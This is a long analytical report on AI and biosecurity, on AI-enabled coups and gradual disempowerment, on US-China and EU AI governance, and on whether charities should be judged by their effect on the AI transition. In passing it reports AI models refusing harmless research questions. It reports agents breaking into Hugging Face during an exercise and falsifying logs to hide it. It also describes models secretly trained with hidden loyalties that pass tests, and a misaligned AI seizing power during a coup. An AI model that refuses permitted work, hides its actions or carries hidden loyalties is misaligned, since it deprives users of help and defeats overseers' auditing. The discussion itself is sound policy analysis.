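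These decisions are consistent with the trial. Hong and colleagues measured how much 2025 models helped a typical novice, and they warn against treating their result as a worst case. A company has to consider the most capable person who might misuse a newer model. Its decision also requires less evidence than a study's conclusion, because if the company waits for proof, that proof may come from an outbreak.

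The trial should lower a company's estimate of the risk, but it doesn't settle whether releasing a model without safeguards is safe. Suppose, to use invented numbers, there is a one-in-twenty chance that such a release adds one in a thousand to the yearly probability of an outbreak that kills ten million people. The release would then cause an expected 500 deaths a year. If the company lowers the one in twenty to one in fifty because of the trial, the expected toll is still 200 deaths a year.

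In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors argues that AI companies should have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed. The null result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat, the author writes, but companies released four new leading models while the trial was running, and safeguards can take months to build. A company can add safeguards later to a model it runs itself, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

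A precautionary label still isn't evidence that a model is dangerous, and the newest models are weaker at some tasks than others. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, November 2026) quotes two experts in pandemic science whom OpenAI had asked to test its latest model. They found it weak at coming up with new biological threats.

### Screening DNA orders

DNA screening was a concern before chatbots, but AI has made it a priority. A pathogen designed on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and many laboratories buy their DNA from specialist companies. To screen an order, a company compares the sequence with databases of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory.

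For years, screening orders was voluntary. Gammack explains that responsible companies want binding rules because screening costs money and delays orders, so a competitor that skips it can win the business.

On 5 November the White House issued a limited DNA screening policy. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. A federal agency will test the screening systems. Researchers who break the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a later president could change it.

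Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that American screening rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want to sell in the United States. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that about 34% of the world's suppliers are in China, and recommends that the two governments discuss screening in their AI talks.

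Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, sets out its targets for 2030 in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). It wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants legitimate customers to be able to buy DNA cheaply and easily.

### Who may ask a model about viruses?

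Safeguards on AI models are a newer priority. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests and use separate software to block suspicious ones. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have programmes that give vetted users more access.

The nonprofit SecureBio sorts biology topics in a similar way in its test of model refusals. It thinks models should refuse to discuss a narrow set of the most dangerous topics, discuss risky ones only with verified researchers, and discuss the rest with everyone. Companies find this hard to get right. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) shows that one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November, a large improvement that still left many such questions unanswered.

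These refusals can hold up useful research. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a scientist reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing patient samples for genetic sequencing. Two models that anyone can download answered it, and a molecular biologist scored both answers at 85%. The safeguard delayed a researcher, but the information was still available elsewhere. Safeguards can still be useful, since the most capable models may know things the others don't, but the availability of other models limits what one company can achieve alone.

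Specialised biology models are harder to protect than chatbots. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, safety methods developed for chatbots don't work well on models that produce genetic sequences instead of sentences. Another option is to control access to the biological data these models learn from. Most of the data would stay open, but researchers would have to show who they are and why they need the data before they could use the small part that could make a model dangerous. This would work only for data that isn't already public, and it could slow down vaccine researchers who need the same data.

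### Building the defences first

Refusals and DNA checks won't stop everyone. In August 2026 RAND, an American think tank, published a strategy that combines nine protective measures. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, restrictions on information and materials might stop an individual with few resources, but a state could probably get around them. Governments therefore also need to detect misuse early and convince other states that an attack wouldn't be worthwhile.

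Many people who expect dangerous abilities to eventually spread conclude that society should build its defences first. Models become cheaper, and developers of open models tend to catch up, so restrictions may only delay the spread. A vaccine factory or a network of disease laboratories takes years to build, so a government that waits until the threat is obvious may finish too late. RAND makes this argument for its own nine measures.

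The argument is weaker for work that AI will soon make much easier. If AI can design a vaccine in days by 2032, years of work on the same vaccine now may be wasted. Factories, trial staff and regulators would still be useful, as they would be for new malaria drugs. A government that accepts the argument should start with whatever takes longest to build and is hardest for AI to speed up.

Unlike masks and clean air, some defensive research can produce dangerous knowledge. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), study lead Steph Guerra says that AI is reshaping biotechnology for good and for bad, and money meant for defence can end up supporting both.

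### What is worth doing even if AI stalls?

An air filter removes a virus from a room whether the virus came from a bat or a laboratory. Masks and protective suits also work against many diseases, and hospitals can use their stocks in an ordinary flu season. A vaccine stockpile is less flexible, because each vaccine protects only against particular diseases and might not work against a newly designed virus. Surveillance for anything unusual in patients or sewage is better preparation for AI than testing only for a fixed list of diseases, and it would also detect a new natural virus sooner.

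For a rough comparison, assume that natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents together create a 2% chance of a severe pandemic each year, and that AI misuse adds between zero and two percentage points. Masks and filters reduce the harm from a pandemic of any origin, so even if AI adds no risk, they are worth half as much as they would be in the worst case. Safeguards inside AI models could be worth a great deal in the worst case but would be worth nothing if AI added no risk.

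The case for DNA screening depends partly on AI. Screening was a sensible precaution before AI, because skilled people could misuse synthetic DNA without a chatbot's help. Better AI makes it more valuable, but also means that suppliers have to keep improving their checks. The case for trials like Hong and colleagues' depends almost entirely on AI, and their results go out of date with each generation of models. But that trial cost only $1.9 million, which is cheap if it helps governments decide how strict to make rules that cost much more.

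### Natural outbreaks and weak health systems

Some people worry that attention to AI draws the field away from natural outbreaks and from countries whose health systems can barely cope with them. When Transformer reviewed the evidence in February 2026, nobody had carried out an AI-enabled biological attack, while familiar infections kill people every day. Clinics without reliable electricity also struggle to keep vaccines cold, whatever caused the outbreak.

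Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University has made a milder version of this point. She considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in the journal Science. She wants more money for vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for pandemics, whether natural or man-made.

People who work on AI risks can reply that the same clinics and laboratories would have to deal with a man-made outbreak, which is another reason to fund them. Some of the money is also new, since OpenAI and Anthropic probably wouldn't have given it to hospitals in Malawi if they had never thought about biological weapons.

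This is a good reply for surveillance, protective equipment and vaccine production, but not for DNA screening or safeguards inside AI models, which do nothing to stop a virus that jumps from an animal to a farmer. The critics would be right to object if a health ministry moved money or scarce staff from disease surveillance to AI policy. A poor country with no major AI company or DNA supplier would usually do better to spend its budget on reliable power, laboratories and trained staff, and leave most of the cost of testing models and screening orders to the countries where those companies operate.

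## What does the AI transition change for democracy and international governance?

Rules on DNA orders and AI models only help if the governments behind them want to protect their citizens. Governments have moral reasons to want this, but they also need people to work, pay taxes and serve in the army. Some researchers fear that AI will remove that need. A few people might use AI to seize power, or institutions might slowly stop needing most people. Both could happen even if AI obeys its owners, so people who work on elections, courts or peace have reason to plan for aligned AI too.

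### A coup without soldiers

Anyone who wants to overthrow a government today needs officers to pass on orders, soldiers to carry them out, and officials to keep the state running. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 paper for Forethought that advanced AI could let a leader seize power without the help of human soldiers and officials. An elected leader could lawfully replace them with AI systems, perhaps to keep up with a rival country. If those systems obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command, the leader could order them to arrest the opposition, and no soldier or official would be there to refuse.

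AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might secretly train a model to serve him but behave normally in every test. Models increasingly help to build their successors, so the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next. If an army bought the model, it would be using a system secretly loyal to him.

The paper's other concern is that a few people may have sole access to the strongest systems. During an intelligence explosion, a company's internal models could be far more capable than any outside the company. An executive or official who controlled them would have the equivalent of thousands of brilliant strategists, hackers and weapons designers, possibly before any judge or legislator knew the models existed.

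Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want companies to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's own executives. They also want independent auditors to look for hidden loyalties in the models, and companies to share their strongest models with several parties so that no faction has a monopoly. They want governments to set rules for the lawful use of military AI and buy it from more than one supplier.

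Auditing may be hard. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. The agents weren't working for a plotter, but the incident shows that auditors can't rely on records the AI can alter.

Suppose each supplier of an army's machines has an independent 5% chance of delivering machines with a hidden loyalty. Using three suppliers instead of one raises the chance that at least some of the machines are disloyal from 5% to about 14%, but lowers the chance that all of them are disloyal from 5% to 0.0125%. Using several suppliers therefore protects against a coup only if no supplier's machines could carry one out alone.

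The weakest premise is that a plotter could get enough physical force without human help. A state would first have to automate most of its army and police, which could take decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about how slowly large organisations change. A plotter could get sole access to a powerful model much sooner, but even with the world's best hacking tools, they would still need people or machines to control the streets. Superhuman AI might shorten the delay by designing robots that factories could build quickly. Slow adoption is still a poor reason to delay the safeguards, because rules for military AI are far easier to write before an army depends on it.

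One reply in the online discussion of the paper is that an AI that took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order would at least be aligned. However, plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover and couldn't easily have other people monitor it, so an attempted coup could also give a misaligned AI a chance to take power for itself.

### Losing influence without a coup

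In the other mechanism, nobody has to want power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the observation that institutions serve people for two reasons. People control them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and cooperation, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter even more than votes. They expect it to weaken in steps:

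1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work. Companies that keep human staff lose business to those that don't, and governments adopt AI for fear of falling behind other countries.
2. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and the state gets more of its revenue from AI profits. It has less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content.
3. Machines take over policing and administration. Officials can no longer soften or refuse an order, and protests become easier to predict and stop.
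4. Companies that have grown rich from AI use their money to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more AI, which makes them richer still.

Elections might continue throughout the AI transition, but politicians would rely on AI to draft laws that few citizens could understand, and voters would have less and less influence over what the state did.

This could happen while people still felt prosperous. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century. If their share fell to 20% while the economy tripled, they would earn as much in total as before (0.2 × 3 = 0.6), but their share of the income the government can tax would be only a third of what it was.

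Kulveit and colleagues support taxing AI revenue, but warn that using the money to pay everyone an income could shift power from citizens to the state, because citizens would depend on its payments. They also suggest measuring the problem by tracking, for example, AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AI makes. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions and limit what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues expect such limits to be stopgaps, because countries that accept them may fall behind those that don't. They also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that represent people's interests, and research on how to keep whole societies of humans and AI systems aligned with human interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for solving the problem.

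Some writers compare states that could live on AI revenue with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway already had free elections and independent courts when it found oil, and it is still a democracy. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. However, Norway still taxes its citizens heavily, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state no longer needed their money.

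The more doubtful premise is that people won't organise to stop the process. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the process back. Societies interpret what is happening to them and fight over it. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly cause upheaval before the AI exists, and that technology might then develop quite differently.

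This is a good objection to treating the slide as the default. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that it may fail because the institutions people would use to resist are also under pressure. The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. A strike can win workers a great deal while companies still need them, but may achieve nothing ten years later. Jedlička's argument is not very reassuring either, since the conflict he expects could itself do serious harm.

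Reducing one of the two dangers can make the other worse. Having several competing AI companies makes it harder for one person to monopolise the strongest models, but competition also pushes companies and states to replace people. A single international project would ease the competition but give whoever ran it extraordinary power.

### What governments did in 2026

AI became a matter for heads of government in 2026. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a separate channel for reporting AI incidents. The Americans call the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers to call AI in general "super intelligence". According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks could cover AI agents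 that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

The White House initially set no start date for the channel and didn't specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share, as InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling each other. In a November speech, Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

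Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Three days before the meeting, the United States tightened its limits on remote access to advanced chips, a move that Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) lists among the new sources of friction.

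The military agreement could make an accidental war less likely if both sides keep to it. It would do very little to prevent a coup, because a president could personally command an army of machines and still comply with it. The Soviet plotters failed because they needed many people to take part and some refused. The agreement is also hard to verify, since an outsider can't tell whether the officer who approved a strike studied it for ten minutes or ten seconds.

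At home, Trump chose a voluntary approach. On 29 September he and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign. The one-page document is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, though Trump called it "morally binding". Each company is to monitor its models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works and report to an independent committee of the board.

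Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common auditor or single testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, because the accord includes outside auditors, which Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar asked for, and the signatories left open the possibility of turning the measures into law. But the reports go to company boards, so the accord doesn't give Washington the incident reporting that Triolo thinks the channel with China needs. Its four layers of checks also give no role to Congress or the courts, even though the accord is between a president and the heads of AI companies, the people best placed to carry out an AI-enabled coup.

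The European Union relies on law instead. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the authorities. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with €50 billion in sales could owe €1.5 billion. The Act's main duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps decide who gets welfare benefits, start later.

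### Courts, reporters and arms inspectors

Much of the older work on democracy becomes more valuable under both mechanisms, because both threaten the limits on power that courts and free media protect. That work also has to change, because many of these limits depend on people being involved in decisions.

Teaching recruits to refuse illegal orders does less good as machines replace soldiers, so reformers would have to write the same duty into the specifications for military AI. A court ruling against a president may have no effect if the president controls the AI systems that carry out government decisions. Judges would need those systems to be designed to follow court orders, and would need access to records that nobody can alter.

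Investigative reporters depend on officials who leak documents. An agency run by AI has fewer potential whistleblowers, which makes legal protection for staff at AI companies more important. Reporters could use AI to read through documents that would once have taken a team months, provided no company or government can cut off their access to the AI.

Arms control may be the hardest to adapt. Inspectors can count missiles, but AI models are harder to track because anyone who has a model's files can copy them. The chips and data centres that run the largest models are easier to find, so an agreement about computing power would be easier to check than one about software. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations between the two countries allow. He still thought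 talks could help each side understand the risks.

A small charity that trains judges or supports local newspapers may not have to change much. It can keep most of its programme and add training on how to question decisions made by AI, and this training would be useful even if AI spreads slowly. The case for such work is strongest where institutions are weak, as in many low- and middle-income countries, because a government there may get AI surveillance before the country has courts that can limit its use.

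### Should present abuses come first?

Many people who work on civil rights think reform should start with what governments already do. The Dutch tax authority, for example, used a scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible benefit fraud. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Such systems already have victims, courts can compensate them, and reformers can see whether a new rule has worked. None of this is true of an AI-enabled coup. This argument for putting present abuses first doesn't depend on whether attention to advanced AI takes money from other work.

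Present abuses can also make later ones easier. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI can raise the chance of a catastrophe without reaching human level. Automated surveillance already gives states more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them. Technology companies can also put pressure on states. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine. On Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's account, limiting police surveillance today also helps address the risk of a catastrophe, though they don't claim that present harms should come first.

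The aims of reducing bias and preventing a seizure of power don't always coincide. If engineers make a face-recognition system equally accurate for every ethnic group, it will lead to fewer wrongful arrests, but it will also be better at picking out every protester in a crowd. That might satisfy someone worried only about bias, but someone worried about a seizure of power would want strict limits on who can use the system and for what.

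The best argument against waiting is that a coup or a slow loss of influence may be impossible to reverse, so nobody could learn from the first case as the Dutch learned from theirs. That justifies some work now on hidden loyalties and rules for military AI, though few civil-rights groups are equipped to do it. Most organisations that defend democracy would do better to begin with measures that help in both cases, such as a right to have a person with real authority review an automated decision, or a requirement that police get a judge's permission before running a facial-recognition search.

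## Should other work be judged by its effect on the AI transition?

A charity that trains judges can point to the fair trials that result. It can also argue that honest courts will help a country keep control of its AI. A donor who judges all work by its effect on the AI transition would care mainly about the second argument, and would expect a similar one from a charity that distributes bednets or campaigns for hens.

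### Robustness and influence

Donors who take AI seriously can judge a project by either of two tests. The robustness test is whether the project would still do good in a world that AI had changed. The influence test is whether it makes the AI transition itself go better.

A project can be robust to the AI transition without influencing it, and the reverse is also possible. Bednets are robust because they provide their benefits within about three years, but it is hard to see how they affect what AI companies do. A safety technique designed for one company's 2024 models was meant to influence the transition, but it isn't robust if the company now builds its models differently.

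The robustness test follows from the context claim, and almost any planner could accept it. The influence test applies the yardstick claim. *Do short AI timelines make other cause areas useless* reconstructs the reasoning behind it. If everything of value in the future has to pass through the AI transition, the only effective thing to do is make the transition go well. People often add that only direct work on AI can do this. Rethink Priorities rejects that addition, because work on animals, pandemics or poverty might help too. It also doubts that the transition is a single event through which everything must pass. Someone who accepts that premise but thinks other work can help still has to show that bednets, for example, make the transition go better.

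### One chance in 40 million

A rough formula shows why the influence test takes over once a donor accepts it:

value of a project ≈ (*r* × *D*) + (Δ*p* × *N*)

*D* is the number of lives the project saves directly, and *r* is the share of that benefit that survives the changes AI brings, which an obsolescence discount is meant to estimate. Δ*p* is the project's effect on the probability that humanity survives the transition, and *N* is the number of people who would die if it does not.

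In July 2026 the funder lowered its bar for health grants to $100 per year of healthy life, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). At that price, a $1 million programme buys 10,000 healthy years, or 200 lives if each person gains 50 years. With 8 billion people at stake, the influence that would match this is

200 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁸

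Counting only the eight billion people alive today, the programme would match its direct benefit of 200 lives if it improved humanity's chances by one in 40 million. An improvement of one in a million would be worth 8,000 lives, or 40 times the direct benefit. For a donor who also counted eight trillion future people, an improvement of about one in 40 billion would be enough. Whether the direct benefit is robust to the transition can change the programme's estimated value by at most 200 lives, but the value of its influence on the transition isn't capped at that amount.

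The calculation is correct, but it settles little, because nobody can measure an effect this small and any estimate has to come from argument. If humanity has a 10% chance of not surviving the transition, a randomised trial with the usual standards (5% significance and 80% power) would need more than 2,000 trillion Earths in each group to detect a change of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸.

The effect may also be harmful. Suppose a programme shifts humanity's chances by one in a million, but the donor is only 51% sure that the shift is for the better. The expected benefit is 2% of 8,000 lives, or 160. If she were 48% sure, the programme would have an expected loss of 320 lives, and it would count as harmful overall even if it were also certain to save 200 people. Few people can tell whether their confidence in such a claim should be 51% or 48%.

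### Do bednets make the world safer?

Effective altruists were already debating the indirect benefits of charity in 2013. They use the term "flow-through effects" for an intervention's indirect, later consequences. In GiveWell's *Flow-through effects* (2013), Karnofsky argued that healthier and richer people go on to solve other problems, and that this could conceivably matter more than the lives a charity saves directly. His evidence was mainly historical. Quality of life has improved on nearly every measure since the Industrial Revolution, and movements for civil rights and the environment look stronger in rich countries. A year later, on GiveWell's blog, he added that past contributions to progress could matter far more to later generations than to the people alive at the time.

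Toby Ord replied that the correlation between wealth and good outcomes doesn't show how much one causes the other. He also thought aid had a far better record of improving health than of raising growth. He argued that even if growth does make people better off, the benefits of a charity's contribution to growth could be tiny next to its direct benefits. Karnofsky agreed that his post was far from conclusive.

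Karnofsky considered catastrophic risks and thought that humanity might have been safer if it had never developed economically, but that from here faster development seemed safer than slower. Someone who fears AI above all may disagree. One commenter on *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* argues that growth will on average do more for AI's capabilities than for its safety. This is a weak objection to bednets, since the countries that receive them have very little of the computing power needed for advanced AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that more prosperous countries might cooperate better and that this could ease international tensions, but it calls the idea speculative. The recipient countries' distance from AI development weakens this argument too, because the effects of a $1 million programme in Malawi would somehow have to reach Washington or Beijing.

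Timing is also a problem, because malaria mostly kills young children. A two-year-old whom a bed net saves in 2027 won't be twenty until 2045. The sooner a donor expects the transition, the less she can count on the people she saves to help with it.

### Animals, pandemics and trust between states

Concern for animals can reach AI more directly, through training text and the people who control AI companies. But nobody has shown that this concern would last in much more powerful systems, and a donor who shares Buhler's doubts about wild animals might not know whether to hope it does.

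The case for judging other work by its effect on the AI transition is strongest for pandemic defence. In April 2026, Coefficient Giving invited proposals to prevent engineered biological threats and improve the response to them, citing AI among its reasons. *Why we’re launching the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship* argues that the worst biological risks are mostly engineered, because evolution favours diseases that reproduce well, not those that kill the most people. On this view, work done during the transition could have unusually large effects.

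A donor can break this case into parts that experts could debate. Suppose AI creates a one-in-1,000 chance of a pandemic that kills everyone, and spending $1 billion on masks, filters and disease surveillance would reduce that chance by 5% (both figures are invented). Each $1 million would then raise humanity's chance of survival by 5 × 10⁻⁸, twice the increase needed to match the health programme. The numbers could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but it is fairly clear that the spending would reduce the risk.

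Trust between states might matter even more, since governments that trust each other have less reason to race on AI. But nobody has measured whether talks like those between the United States and China make either country more cautious, and most peace charities work on conflicts far from both countries. A mediator between two villages in South Sudan may save many lives without any plausible effect on AI.

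### Lewis's suspicion

A malaria donor might conclude from this that bednets are also the best way to improve the AI transition. Gregory Lewis, a doctor, gives her good reason to distrust that conclusion in *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). He describes an opera enthusiast who thinks that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When a friend says she cares more about human welfare, he says that donating to the opera is best for that too.

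Lewis accepts that what is good for one cause is usually somewhat good for another. But the best option for one is rarely the best for both, partly because specialising in one goal means doing less for the other, and partly because of chance. Suppose 1,000 charities are scored on fighting malaria and on improving the AI transition, both sets of scores follow a bell curve, and the correlation between them is 0.5, which seems generous. The best malaria charity would then typically rank only about fiftieth on AI.

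Lewis also suspects that people tend to end the argument once it supports the cause they already favour. Defenders of poverty charities say that direct work on the far future is speculative, but then rely on the far-future benefits of reducing poverty, which are speculative too, and rarely compare the two. Lewis finds a similar pattern in animal welfare. If helping animals mattered mainly for its effect on the far future, advocates should choose different projects from those that spare today's animals the most suffering, yet they usually recommend the same ones. Judging projects by their influence on AI would probably favour work on training text and company policies over cage-free pledges.

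None of this shows that the donor is wrong, since a biased person can be right. Lewis admits that he once made such arguments for global poverty himself. He also says that some people have other reasons to choose global poverty as a cause, such as believing that they owe nothing to people who may never exist. His objection applies to a donor who accepts the influence test and then finds that it changes nothing.

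In the comments on the 2013 post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that if solving one problem helps people ten times as much as solving another, its flow-through effects will probably be about ten times as large too. Counting these effects changes the ranking only if one programme produces more indirect benefit for each unit of direct benefit. Beckstead also doubted that funding bednets could be a better way to track asteroids, for example, than funding people who want to track them.

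Karnofsky replied with an example in which the indirect route does more good. A donor has a 10% chance of solving an easy problem, which would save 1,000 lives, and a 0.1% chance of solving a hard one, which would save a million. If only direct effects count, working on the easy problem saves an expected 100 lives and working on the hard one saves 1,000. But if one in a hundred of the people she saves then tries the hard problem with the same 0.1% chance of success, solving the easy problem creates about a 1% chance of solving the hard one.

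Karnofsky concluded that the easy problem was about ten times better. He seems to have left out that she has only a 10% chance of solving it. With that included, the easy problem is worth about 1,100 lives, so the two problems are nearly equal in value. Beckstead thought such examples might apply where success is all-or-nothing and changes the world enormously. AI safety may be such a case, but one in a hundred of the people saved would still have to work on AI safety in time and as well as the donor could.

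*Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* offers ten deliberately weak arguments that convergence shouldn't be surprising. One uses Ord's estimates, which imply that a person has roughly a 1-in-600 chance each year of dying in an existential catastrophe, about thirty times the figure the post gives for malaria. So even a donor who cares only about people alive today might want to prevent such catastrophes. A commenter doubts that this would be as cost-effective as malaria nets. Even if it is, the argument favours work on catastrophes and doesn't help a malaria charity pass the influence test.

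The post's author admits that the case feels contrived and that someone could collect as many weak arguments for the opposite view. But they also suggest, sensibly, that the answer may depend on the person. A programmer may have to choose between working on AI safety and earning money for bednets, while an official who can make government less short-sighted may help both causes.

### Cluelessness

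Philosophers call it cluelessness when we have no good grounds to say whether an action's long-run effects will be good or bad overall. Some unknown effects needn't affect a decision. A lorry carrying bednets might delay a stranger and change whom he meets that day, but this is as likely to turn out well as badly, so a donor can ignore it. Other effects are harder to dismiss because there are specific reasons to expect both good and harm. Growth may make countries more cooperative, but it may also speed up AI, and nobody knows how to weigh the two effects.

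The commenter who was worried about growth points out that even a well-tested programme has long-run effects, which probably outweigh the short-run ones if future people count equally. Choosing programmes with good evidence about the next few years therefore doesn't help, because that evidence, such as a trial that shows fewer deaths from malaria, doesn't measure the long-run effects.

*Five ways to handle flow-through effects* lists ignoring them as one option. A donor might do this because they are too complicated to estimate, because she thinks they fade quickly, or because she thinks good short-term effects are the best available sign of good later ones. Rethink Priorities argues similarly that if AI might help or hinder a project and nobody knows which, the possibilities can cancel out, so the original plan remains the best bet. This is reasonable for the stranger and the lorry, but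 less so when there are specific reasons to expect help and specific reasons to expect harm.

Direct work on AI has the same problem, since safety research might make transformative AI more likely or bring it sooner. Cluelessness is therefore a poor reason to move money from bednets to AI. It counts more strongly against judging other projects by their effect on the transition, because a donor can't do that without knowing whether the effect is good. She may know enough in a few cases, such as masks and air filters, but hardly for bednets.

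### Two hundred lives or a tiny chance

Even a donor who was sure of the direction might object to giving up 200 lives for a one-in-40-million chance of making any difference, because 200 people would almost certainly die and nothing would come of it. If she also counted trillions of future people, she would have to accept still worse odds, and anyone with a vivid enough story about the future could persuade her to give them money.

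Defenders of AI work can answer that the probability looks tiny only because $1 million is a small part of a large effort. At the same rate, $400 billion would improve humanity's chances by one percentage point, and a donor can form an opinion about whether AI safety work on that scale would achieve that. If she thinks $10 billion would be enough, then by her estimate AI grants do 40 times as much good as the health programme.

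Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the funder committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. To do as much good as health grants at the current funding bar, that money would have to improve humanity's chances by about one in 240,000. It may well have improved them by more, but nobody can check.

This is a good reply for work meant to reduce the risk from AI. It doesn't work for claims about the side effects of bednets, because hardly anyone would propose spending $400 billion on bednets to make AI safer.

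### Valuing people for their usefulness

Under the influence test, a child's survival also seems to matter mainly for its effect on AI. Karnofsky wrote in his 2013 post that if indirect effects matter most, helping people who are well placed to help others is particularly valuable, compared with simply reducing the suffering of people who aren't. By that reasoning, a clinic for engineers in California could deserve more money than one for farmers in Malawi even if it saved fewer people, but most doctors would be appalled by a hospital that chose its patients this way.

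A defender can say that the test values everyone for their own sake, which is why the survival of 8 billion people counts for so much. She can consider the farmer's life precious and still believe that her money protects more people elsewhere. That answers the charge against funding AI work, but it doesn't justify ranking patients by their usefulness. Someone who wants to avoid ranking them could use the test to choose between causes but not between people. This restriction is a little awkward, because the argument for judging causes by their influence applies equally to patients. A donor who insists on the restriction already accepts that some things matter more than the AI transition when she decides whom to help.

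### Separate budgets for separate worldviews

Another reply is to judge different kinds of work by different standards. In 2016 Karnofsky described how his organisation, now Coefficient Giving, practises worldview diversification, which means putting significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible instead of funding only its best guess. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview diversification* now lists four: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a view that includes animals. Within the health budget, the organisation compares a bednet grant with other grants by measurable gains in wellbeing, and doesn't have to estimate its effect on AI.

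Uncertainty alone doesn't justify this. Suppose a donor thinks the influence test has only a 30% chance of being right, but that if it is, AI work does 40 times as much good as bednets. AI work would still do about 12 times as much good in expectation. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *EA “Worldviews” Need Rethinking* that the usual list of worldviews poorly justifies large grants to global health, given the competition from animal welfare and existential risk.

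Rethink Priorities replies that putting everything into one cause requires extreme confidence about moral weights, the effects of our actions and how to treat risk, and that each extra dollar tends to do less good as a field gets more money. Diminishing returns would eventually justify moving money out of AI, but at 12 to 1 that would take a very long time. The better argument for separate budgets is that the figure of 40 is a guess. A donor who would change it to 4 or 400 after one good conversation shouldn't use it to decide whether 200 people live.

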